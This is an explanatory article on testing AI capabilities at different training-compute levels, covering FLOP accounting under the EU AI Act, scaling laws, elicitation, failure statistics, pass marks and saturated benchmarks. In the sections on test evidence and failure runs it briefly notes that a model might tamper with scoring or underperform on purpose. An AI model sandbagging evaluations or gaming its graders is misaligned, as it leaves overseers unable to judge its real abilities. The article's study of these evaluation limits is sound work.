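# Testing what AI models can do at different levels of compute before they are deployed

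## What it means to test a model at a given level of compute

Capability evaluations test what an AI model can do, such as finding flaws in software or guiding a beginner through a laboratory procedure. Developers and government institutes run them before a model goes into use. Testing at different levels of compute means running the same evaluations on models trained with different amounts of computation. Evaluators do this to learn how ability changes with scale and what a larger model, not yet trained, is likely to do. The results matter to law and policy because regulators and companies already treat the amount of computation used to train a model as a sign of how capable, and therefore how dangerous, it may be. Under the European Union's AI Act, for example, developers take on extra duties once a model's training passes a fixed amount of computation.

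### How developers make and use a language model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and the rules for calculating with them. Given some text, it produces a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Developers set the weights through training, which has two main stages.

In pretraining, the model works through trillions of tokens of text, predicting each token from the ones before it. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than a hundred experts, pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which can continue a text in almost any style but does not reliably answer questions or follow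 instructions. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes most other techniques in modern AI as ways of harnessing the intelligence that this simple process produces.

Post-training covers everything after that. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and an algorithm strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. The reward may come from people's ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether code runs or a sum is correct. Raschka (2026) writes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pretraining gives the model knowledge, post-training gives it access to that knowledge, and the harness lets it apply the knowledge. The harness is the software that connects the model to tools such as a web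 browser or a command line.

During training, developers regularly save a copy of the model's weights, called a checkpoint. Each checkpoint is a working model, so evaluators can test it while training continues.

Inference means running a model after it has been trained. Each token of output takes some computation, so long answers take more than short ones. Since late 2024 the leading models have been "reasoning" models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. The same trained model can solve harder problems if it is allowed to write more of these steps, so its ability depends partly on how much computation it gets during inference.

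Pretraining has usually used by far the most compute of any stage in training a single model. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) put fine-tuning at around 1% of pretraining compute, and at 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model. Their figures predate the heavy use of reinforcement learning in reasoning models, so the share is probably higher now. At the company level, the research institute Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving users. Research took a higher share in 2024, and most of that went to experiments rather than final training runs. A released model's training compute is therefore a modest share of the compute its developer used.

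### FLOP, and a sense of scale

Compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the form computers use for decimals. Training compute is the total number of operations in a training run, and is easily confused with a chip's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip common in data centres a few years ago, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second. A week has 604,800 seconds, so one chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. It would take about a year to reach 10^22.

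The amounts of compute that matter for policy run from about 10^22 to a little over 10^26 FLOP, where each increase of one in the exponent means ten times as much compute. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted a treaty to halt the development of superintelligent AI. In *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, MIRI calculates that sixteen H100 chips, the generation after the A100, would need 730 days to perform 10^24 FLOP. Scaling that estimate up and down gives the middle column below.

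| Training compute | Time on sixteen H100 chips | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | about a week | more than hobbyists would use by accident, in MIRI's view |
| 10^23 FLOP | about ten weeks | MIRI's proposed limit on further training of existing models |
| 10^24 FLOP | two years | costs around $1 million; the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much |
| 10^25 FLOP | twenty years | the line in the EU's AI Act |
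| 10^26 FLOP | two hundred years | the largest known run took about five times as much |

That largest known run produced Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, and Epoch AI estimates that it used roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At MIRI's price of a million dollars for 10^24 FLOP, such a run would cost $500 million. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives about the same figure for the computing cost of a frontier training run. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, the frontier moves down one row of the table roughly every seventeen months.

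How to count the operations in a real run, where chips idle and developers publish little, is a subject of its own.

### Why more compute has tended to mean more capability

A model with more parameters can store more patterns, and a larger body of text contains more patterns to store. Increasing either the parameters or the text takes more operations. As developers increase them together, the model's predictions improve smoothly enough that researchers can fit formulas, known as scaling laws, to the trend.

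In these formulas, pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text. Raschka explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words, looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and takes the negative natural logarithm. The tester repeats this for each token and averages the results. In an invented example, a small model gives the last three words probabilities of 0.05, 0.4 and 0.1. The negative logarithms are 3.00, 0.92 and 2.30, and the loss is their average, 2.07. A larger model gives the same words probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2, for a loss of 1.54. Perplexity expresses the loss on another scale, as the number e raised to the power of the loss. Here it falls from 7.9, about the uncertainty of a choice among eight equally likely words, to 4.6, about that of a choice among four or five. In practice, testers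 use much more than one sentence, and they choose text that the model did not see in training.

Loss matters because a model that predicts the next line of a proof or a program well has usually learned something about mathematics or programming, and lower loss has gone along with better results on tasks. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) relates task results to pretraining compute, using scores for about seven thousand models and checkpoints from 2022 to 2026, most of them with weights that anyone can download. For each amount of pretraining compute, it estimates a near-ceiling, the score that only the top 2% of post-trained models exceed. At 10^24 FLOP, the near-ceiling was 54% on the hardest level of a set of competition mathematics problems and 42% on a set of graduate-level science questions. On all six benchmarks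 in the paper, the fitted near-ceiling rises with compute along an S-shaped curve, flattening towards the top.

### Why the link is loose

In the same results, models with similar compute scored very differently, and among base models a larger one sometimes scored below a smaller one. In mathematics, the best score achievable with a fixed amount of compute also rose over time. Zhang and colleagues can therefore use a compute figure to estimate roughly how good a model could become under the training methods of its day, but not how good a particular model is.

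One reason is that developers keep finding algorithms and data that give the same performance with fewer operations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a two- to sixfold reduction per year. At a threefold reduction per year, an ability that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP in two years. A fixed compute limit therefore allows more capable models every year. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than the company's earlier GPT-4.5, yet it does better on a range of benchmarks.

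Post-training is another. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 for general capability and o3 scored 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect this gain because it doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning stage, as Anthropic's chief science officer Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from OpenAI's published loss figures that the company's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. That period has since ended, as OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since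 early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025, according to calculations by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) for the evaluation organisation METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*.

Epoch AI finds in *Have AI capabilities accelerated* that progress sped up around the time developers began to scale inference compute, use more reinforcement learning and train models to reason in writing. These changes came within a few months of each other, so their effects are hard to separate. One of Epoch AI's four measures, based on a programming benchmark that allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no speed-up. This suggests that the size of the gain depends a good deal on the test conditions.

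### Capability and propensity

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses a definition from philosophy, in which having a capability means that one would reliably succeed at a task if one "tried". The word is in quotation marks because it is unclear whether a language model tries to do anything. The definition still separates two things that a test score mixes together: capability, which is what a system can do, and propensity, which *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) describes as what it tends to do.

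A chatbot trained to refuse questions about dangerous viruses might refuse every question on a virology test and score zero. That score is good evidence of its propensity to refuse but almost no evidence of how much virology it knows. Someone might still reach that knowledge by rewording the questions or fine-tuning the chatbot to stop refusing. Less obvious tendencies also affect scores. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes a system with strong communication skills but little tendency to manipulate, which is less likely to succeed at persuasion tasks than its skills alone would suggest. In the paper's experiments, systems with similar capabilities but different propensities, such as aversion to risk, performed differently in predictable ways.

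A capability evaluation has to help the model do its best, through good prompts, suitable tools, repeated attempts and sometimes extra training. Evaluators call this elicitation. Even when they do it well, a string of failures may only show that nobody found the right approach, whereas one genuine success shows that the model can do the task at least sometimes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that results depend heavily on the particular prompts and examples, which makes it hard to prove that a system cannot do something dangerous.

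### What developers can know before training, and what only afterwards

Compute is only a rough indicator of capability, but regulators use it because a developer can calculate it before a training run begins, from the planned size of the model and the amount of data. Evaluations measure capability, but they require a model that already exists. MIRI would prefer limits on capabilities, but points out that by the time a test reveals a dangerous ability, it may already be too late to contain the model. Compute limits are also harder to cross by accident, since the developer chooses how much compute to use.

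Rules for AI models can use two kinds of threshold. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which some duty applies, such as notifying a regulator or running evaluations. A capability threshold is a described ability, such as giving a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. Once a model has that ability, the developer must apply specified safeguards or make specified decisions. Heim and Koessler recommend using the two in sequence, with compute as an easy first filter to pick out the models worth a close look, and evaluations against capability thresholds to determine which safeguards those models need. The compute filter will flag some large models that pose little danger and miss some small ones that pose a lot.

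Capability thresholds are also hard to apply because test results are often ambiguous. In 2025, several developers had not shown that their models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons, but released the models with additional safeguards because they could not rule it out.

As a hypothetical example, a company plans a training run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP. This exceeds the EU's threshold of 10^25, so months ahead the company notifies the European Commission and sets aside staff and chips for evaluations. It first trains several much smaller models, tests them on a set of hacking exercises, and extrapolates that the large model will solve 30% of the set. Under its own policy, the company cannot generally release a model that solves half the exercises until it has stronger safeguards against misuse. During the run, at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, evaluators test a checkpoint, which solves 22%,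 in line with the forecast. After pretraining, the model goes through two months of reinforcement learning. Given tools and ten attempts at each exercise, the finished model solves 56%. The forecast was far too low because the small models behind it had gone through hardly any reinforcement learning. The company postpones the general release, asks outside testers to repeat the exercises, and meanwhile gives access only to security firms it has vetted. If the model had solved 35% with the same training compute, the company could have released it on the planned date.

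## Deciding what the test has to show

Before choosing a test, evaluators need to decide which claim its results should support. Here, K stands for a dangerous ability, such as taking over a company's computer network without human help, and C stands for an amount of training compute. People debating AI rules often confuse four claims about K that need very different evidence.

| Claim | What it covers | Evidence it needs |
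|---|---|---|
| This model has K | One model, and at least one way of using it | One genuine success |
| This model lacks K | One model, and every way of using it | Failures under the best methods an attacker could bring, and reasons to think nobody will find better ones |
| No model trained with less than C FLOP has K | Every model below C, including those nobody has trained yet | Failures by the strongest models below C, and a limit on what better training methods could add |
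| The next model, at a stated multiple of C, will still lack K | One planned model, and every way of using it | A trend across earlier models, and a margin for error in the trend |

A model's successes on a test set lower bounds on its ability, to use the term in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024). Evaluators still have to check that the model did not memorise the answer, tamper with the scoring or guess. Random guessing gets a four-option question right a quarter of the time, but it would almost never complete a long attack on a network.

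A model that fails a test may still have the capability being tested. In one case Barnett and Thiergart cite, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software flaws in the original test and 71% once other researchers gave it better supporting software. The claim that a model lacks K is easier to test if it is restated as the claim that nobody with a given budget and skill can get K out of the model. Evaluators can then try to outdo such an attacker, and they have some advantages, such as access to versions of the model that do not refuse. Barnett and Thiergart accept this approach in principle for misuse, but they doubt that evaluators could match a state, and evaluators would lose that advantage if the model's weights were stolen. They see no equivalent for a model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no tester managed to draw out.

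*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) sets out how a developer could argue that a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities. The developer splits the risk into scenarios, each with an attacker, a method and a target, and derives test tasks from them. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) argues that testing the easiest scenarios is enough, since a model that fails those will very likely fail the harder ones. That holds only if models and people find the same things hard, and Barnett and Thiergart warn that the abilities of the two may differ radically. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) finds it difficult to quantify how much confidence such an argument deserves. In *The Singapore Consensus*, a statement of research priorities from a conference of more than a hundred people, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) conclude that tests cannot yet rule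 out a given harmful capability.

A claim about every model below C is even harder to support, because it covers models trained on data and with methods that nobody has tried, and a single counterexample would refute it. In *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agrees with Heim and Koessler that compute thresholds should be used only as a first filter. Narrow models are a particular problem, since a model trained mainly on genetic sequences may be small and still good at designing them. The claim would be easier to defend if it named a date and a class of models, for example "no general-purpose language model trained with less than C before the end of 2027 will have K". Supporting it would still require an estimate of how fast training methods will improve.

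A claim about the next model covers much less, since the developer already knows roughly how it will train that model. The usual approach, as Barnett and Thiergart describe it, is to look for precursors, easier abilities that should appear before K. If the current model lacks even these, the developer assumes that a limited amount of further scaling is safe. This works only if the gap in compute between a precursor and K is wider than the gap between tests. If a developer tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and K appears at three times the compute of its precursor, a model can acquire both between two tests. One improvement in training could also produce both at once, and then no schedule of tests would give a warning.

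### Kinds of test and what they cost

The Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) sorts developers' tests into three categories. Relative assessments compare a new model with one that evaluators have already examined. Bottleneck assessments test for the specific abilities that people now lack and would need to cause severe harm. Threat simulations reproduce a large part of an attack from start to finish.

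Relative assessments mostly use automated question sets and take a few days. If a new model scores clearly below one that proved safe to release, its developer can infer that the new model is probably safe too. Writing good questions costs more than running them. METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026) estimates $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which covers laboratory troubleshooting, and gives $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a broader set of biology tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a VCT score of 0.58 for that model, compared with 0.59 for Claude Mythos 5 and 0.55 for Claude Opus 5. With an older version of the testing software, Mythos 5 had scored 0.56 and Opus 5 had scored 0.59, which reverses their order. Gaps of a few hundredths are therefore too small to show that one model is safer than another.

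Bottleneck assessments take from a few days to a couple of weeks for a model near a threshold. In one of Anthropic's assessments, the model receives RNA sequences with scores from an undisclosed experiment, predicts the scores of other sequences, and designs new ones that should score highly. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics had already given the task to 57 people with strong skills in machine learning and biology. Averaged over eight attempts, Mythos 5.1 did better than at least three-quarters of them at both prediction and design. Anthropic considers the skill necessary but not sufficient for designing new biological sequences, so this success doesn't show that the model can design them, though a failure would have been evidence that the model lacks this ability. Bottleneck tests also depend on experts choosing the right bottleneck, and the Forum notes that an attacker might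 combine two models that each fail a different test.

Long agent tasks, in which a model works alone with tools for the equivalent of hours or days, can serve either purpose. METR times hired programmers on such tasks, then estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The suite in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) has 228 tasks, 31 of which take people eight hours or more. Time horizons put models from different years on one scale, but only for well-defined work. Timing people is also expensive. Lee (2026) calculates in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that one human attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000 at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour.

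UK AISI built a threat simulation called "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a person about 20 hours. UK AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, doing so in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The model solved 73% of expert-level exercises that test one skill at a time, and the gap between the two results shows how much harder it is to chain the skills together. A newer checkpoint later finished the simulation in six of ten attempts. It also solved a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which no earlier model had solved, in three of ten. UK AISI notes that the networks are small and undefended and that the attacker starts inside, so success does not prove that a model could break into a well-guarded company.

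Trials with human participants measure how much a model helps people, which evaluators call uplift. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to do tasks that model the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Four people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five without. According to METR, the trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for over a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running.

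The result surprised most of the experts who had made forecasts, but it is weak evidence that AI gave no help. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so it includes both a large reduction and more than a doubling. With so few completions, a trial of this size would probably miss a true doubling. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, and 69% of the group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group. The trial used models from mid-2025, so we can learn little from it about how much today's models could help a novice.

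### What a run of failures shows

Suppose that a model makes 50 independent attempts at a task and fails every time. Its true success rate, p, may be zero, or merely low enough that 50 failures in a row are unsurprising. The probability of 50 failures is (1 − p)^50, and the 95% upper bound is the value of p that brings this down to 5%:

(1 − p)^50 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 5.8%

If the true success rate were higher than 5.8%, the chance of at least one success would have been more than 95%. A common shortcut, dividing three by the number of attempts, gives 6%.

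At a success rate of 5.8%, an attacker who tried 100 times would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.05^(100/50), or 99.75%. A test would need far more failed attempts to rule this out.

| Failures in a row | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | almost 100% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 99.75% |
| 299 | 1% | 63% |
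| 2,995 | 0.1% | 9.5% |

UK AISI gave Mythos Preview ten attempts at its network simulation. Even if all ten failed, there would still be a lot of doubt about whether the model could succeed with more attempts. How much this matters depends on how much time and money another attempt takes. A hacker can often see at once whether an attack worked and rerun it for a few dollars, whereas someone growing a virus may spend weeks on each attempt.

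The calculation assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success and that the attempts fail for unrelated reasons. In practice, the attempts share a prompt, a set of tools, a time limit and the same gaps in the model's knowledge. If a wrong setting cuts the model off from the network it is supposed to attack, 50 failures are no more informative than one. A model that underperforms on purpose will also fail every time for a single reason.

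In an invented example, the 50 attempts are ten at each of five tasks. If the model either always solves a task or always fails it, the evaluators have only five independent results, and the upper bound rises from 5.8% to 45%. If the correlation between attempts at the same task is 0.5, a standard correction from survey statistics divides 50 by 1 + (9 × 0.5). The 50 attempts then count as about nine independent ones, and the bound is 28%.

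Running 50 different tasks once each avoids much of this problem, but the bound then applies to the average success rate over all tasks of that kind. A model could solve one task in twenty every time, fail the rest, and still have an average below 5.8%. In either design, the bound holds only for the prompts and tools the evaluators used, and an attacker may use others.

### Turning a capability threshold into a pass mark

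A capability threshold is described in words, so evaluators have to decide which test score corresponds to it. At that score, the pass mark, a developer starts to act as if the model may have the ability. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold, for example, is the ability to give people with basic technical training significant help in making and using known chemical or biological weapons. Specialists identify the steps that currently stop such people, evaluators build tests of those steps, and human experts' scores serve as a reference. If a novice using the model scores far below expert level on a step, the Forum says, developers can take this as evidence that the step is still a barrier.

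Anthropic's pass mark is 0.221 on VCT, which is the experts' average score, and 0.80 on two longer virology tasks. Mythos 5.1 scored above the pass mark on all three, with 0.58 on VCT and 0.81 and 0.87 on the longer tasks. Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident that the model has crossed the threshold, but it treats the model as if it had.

The cutoff should be lower than the score evaluators think is dangerous, because tests can understate ability and users find better methods after release. Suppose that the danger begins at 60% on a set of 200 tasks, and that better tools have typically added up to 15 points in the year after a release. For a score near 40%, the standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 200), or 3.5 points, and a one-sided 95% margin is 1.645 times that, or about 6 points. Subtracting 15 and 6 from 60 gives a cutoff of 39%. A model that scores 42% is over the cutoff, although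 its score is 18 points below the danger level. More precise measurement would allow smaller margins, as Song and colleagues point out, and so fewer false alarms.

Grading errors can be as large as a margin like this one. In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had an automated judge and three experts rate how harmful models' answers were. The judge ranked the answers in broadly the same order as the experts but scored them about 18 points higher on a 100-point scale. Such an error would leave comparisons between models largely intact but make a fixed pass mark unreliable.

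A score above the pass mark does not always show that a model has crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic's higher threshold, CB-2, is the ability to replace the rare specialists whom a team would need to develop a new kind of weapon. Mythos 5.1 exceeded the marks on both automated tests for CB-2, yet Anthropic concluded that it had not crossed the threshold, largely because expert testers found its original ideas weak and its strategic judgement poor. Of three chemistry experts, two rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's and the third gave it zero. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees with the conclusion but objects that it may rest on the opinions of fewer than ten experts. It also estimates that the people who took the RNA test had resources costing two to ten times as much as the model's, so the model's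 scores may understate its ability.

### Saturated tests and tests unlike real work

A test can help rule out an ability only while models still fail it. Models used to score below experts on biology question sets, which was clear evidence that they lacked expert-level ability. But by early 2025, according to METR, OpenAI's o3 was outperforming 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Evaluators call a test saturated when the leading models score close to the maximum. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot legitimately score much above 93%. Lee notes that leading models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, a range narrow enough that the differences could be noise.

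METR's time horizons saturate differently, by becoming more and more uncertain. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 12 hours. Its confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours because the suite had too few tasks that the model could not do. A METR researcher told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved an earlier estimate of 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) finds that leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, lowers the model's estimate by 40%.

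Harder tests take time to build, and models improve in the meantime. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the expanded suite as nearly saturated. According to a METR comment in *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR*, models partly saturated a further set of long tasks while it was still in development. Anthropic no longer runs its older automated tests of AI research ability because recent models beat the best human scores on many of them. It now relies on its staff's experience of using the model in daily work and on measures of the company's research pace.

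A test that still separates models may measure the wrong thing. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model designs DNA fragments meant to get past the screening done by companies that make DNA to order. The automatic grading can reject designs that might work and accept some that would not produce a functioning virus, so Anthropic plans to drop the test. A model that answers questions well may also be poor at helping a beginner in a laboratory. For their trial, Hong and colleagues picked models that did well on biology benchmarks, but those models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and reagents for one of the core tasks.

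Trials can also understate what a model makes possible. About 40% of the participants with AI never uploaded a photograph of their work, though the models could have used one to look for mistakes. Someone with more practice, or with software that others build after a model's release, might get considerably more help from the same model.

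## Counting the compute that went into a model

To compare models trained with different amounts of compute, evaluators need to know how much each one used. Developers can calculate this from the size of the model and its training data, or from the chips they used and how long they ran. Both calculations are simple for pretraining. Deciding which other work to include is harder, and that choice can change the total severalfold.

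### Two methods, worked on one model

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. For such a model, the usual formula is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

When the model predicts a token, it performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more per parameter.

The other method starts from the hardware:

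training compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

Meta has published enough about its Llama 3.1 405B model to try both. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta pretrained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

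6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta also reports 30.84 million hours of training on H100 chips, or 1.11 × 10^11 seconds, and utilisation between 38% and 43%. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At 40% utilisation, this gives:

(1.11 × 10^11) × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.40 ≈ 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP

The hardware figure is 16% higher, partly because the first formula leaves out the work of relating each token to the others in its context, which adds a few per cent here. The rest of the gap probably comes from the chip hours, which can include crashes, repeated work and later stages of training, whereas the first formula assumes a single clean pass through the data.

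The hardware method is easy to get wrong. Nvidia also advertises a peak speed twice as high, which applies only when the chip can skip half the numbers because they are zero. Utilisation is often a guess. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) assumes 50% in its worked examples, and that figure would give 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama.

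One of those examples shows why it helps to try both methods. The Commission estimates 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP for an unnamed model with a billion parameters, from 370,000 hours on H100 chips. The first formula gives that total only if the model was trained on about 108 trillion tokens, three times as many as any other model on the Commission's list. The chips probably ran far below half their peak speed, or the hours include work on something else.

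*Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, compares the two methods on 23 models and finds that they differ by a factor of about 1.4 on average. It recommends that developers report both figures and use the geometric mean, which for Llama is about 4.1 × 10^25. The Commission instead lets developers choose a method, as long as they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30%. A developer that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may therefore have used as much as 1.17 × 10^25, above the EU's threshold of 10^25.

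Mixture-of-experts models contain many blocks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them, so the first formula should count only the parameters active for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for any one token, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. With the active parameters, the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. With all of them, it gives 6.0 × 10^25, which is 18 times too high and wrongly puts the model above the EU's threshold. The Commission offers the formula only for dense models and defines its first term as total parameters, so a developer that copied it for a mixture-of-experts model would make this mistake. The hardware method needs no change for these models.

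### What to include

The European Commission's general rule is that developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. The rule comes from its July 2025 guidelines, which are not binding but in which the Commission explains how it will enforce the AI Act. That version was still on its website in August 2026, the month it gained the power to fine developers.

Compute used for reinforcement learning counts toward the total, and most of it can go into producing the attempts that the model learns from. Erben and colleagues give the extreme example of AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind trained to play Go by having it play against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, and training on that move took about 10^11 FLOP. Counting only the training step would have missed more than 99% of the compute.

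The Commission also counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning training data produced by a model, unless that data is publicly available. This includes discarded data, so if a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. The amount can be large. Epoch AI estimates that generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4, which relied unusually heavily on it, took compute equal to about 25% of the pretraining budget.

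In distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". The Commission leaves out the compute used to train the teacher but counts the compute the teacher uses to generate private training data. It also leaves out the compute used to train reward models, which score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning.

A developer that merges several models by combining their weights adds up the training compute of all of them. If it instead expands a smaller model, starting from that model's weights, it also counts the compute used to train the smaller model. Erben and colleagues warn that a merged model's abilities do not grow in proportion to the summed compute, so the rule could discourage merging, which is a useful technique.

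Compute spent on safety tests or on failed experiments that only taught the developer's staff lessons does not count. Fine-tuning by the original developer counts even after release, because the Commission treats later versions as the same model. A model can therefore cross a threshold months after release.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue for a much broader count that covers all the compute a developer uses on the way to the final system, including teacher models and abandoned branches of training. Otherwise, they argue, a developer can lower a model's reported total by moving work into steps that are not counted. They cite DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted $6 million budget leaves out the training of DeepSeek-R1, even though V3 learned partly from R1's outputs. According to Casper and colleagues, the Commission's draft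 guidelines did count teacher models, so the final version is narrower.

They would allow two main exemptions. One is for existing open resources, since anyone can use them. The other is for work done only to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that developers have no reason to skimp on it. Much safety work also makes a model more useful, so developers would have to justify each exemption in an itemised report that auditors could check.

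### How the choice moves a model across a threshold

In an invented example, a company pretrains a dense model with 200 billion parameters on 6.5 trillion tokens. Some of those tokens come from a private model with 500 billion parameters, which generated 1.5 trillion tokens. The company kept a tenth of them. Generating text takes only two operations per parameter for each token, so generating all 1.5 trillion took 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The table shows three ways to count the model's compute, in units of 10^24 FLOP.

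| Work | Pretraining and post-training only | Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 7.8 | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, including the model's attempts | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Generating data with the larger model | – | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Training the larger model | – | – | 30 |
| Reward model and abandoned runs | – | – | 1.2 |
| Total | 9.0 | 10.5 | 41.7 |

The EU's threshold is 10 in these units. The model is below it if the company counts only pretraining and post-training, just above it under the Commission's guidelines, and far above it under the broader count. The total under the guidelines exceeds 10 only because it includes the data the company discarded. Counting only the tenth that the company kept would give 9.15.

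The company could also get back under the threshold by publishing the generated data, because the Commission excludes publicly accessible synthetic data. Anticipating this kind of move, Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators still count anything a developer released shortly before it began work on a model, for example within the previous six months.

### Models modified by someone else

The European Commission considers a company that modifies another company's model to be the provider of a new model, with its own legal duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the cutoff is instead a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model in the EU's highest-risk class and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for other general-purpose models.

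The Commission set the limit relative to the original model's compute because fine-tuning on the same data takes more compute on a larger model. For very large models, though, a third of that compute can exceed the EU's threshold for an entire model. A third of Llama 3.1 405B's pretraining compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so a company could train it further with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above that threshold, and stay within the limit. The Commission calls the rule indicative, so it could treat such a case differently, and it accepts that few modifications currently reach a third.

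Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, propose counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original compute. They derive this from a scaling law in which loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15. Random variation in the loss is about 1%, so they look for an improvement of 2%, which they can confidently tell apart from chance:

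0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144, or 14.4% more compute

By the same formula, training up to the Commission's one-third limit would lower a model's loss by about 4%. Both figures describe general improvement from more training of the same kind, but fine-tuning can improve a particular skill with much less compute. Erben and colleagues cite a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose score on school mathematics problems rose from 45% to 68% with about 2% more compute. Evaluators concerned about one dangerous skill would need to retest a model after modifications that use far less compute than either limit.

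### Getting more capability from the same count

Pistillo and Villalobos also describe ways to make a model more capable without raising its official compute count much. In model expansion, a developer trains a small model, adds parameters, and continues training. Because part of the larger model is already trained, it needs less compute than a model of the same size trained from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos report savings of 20% to 76%.

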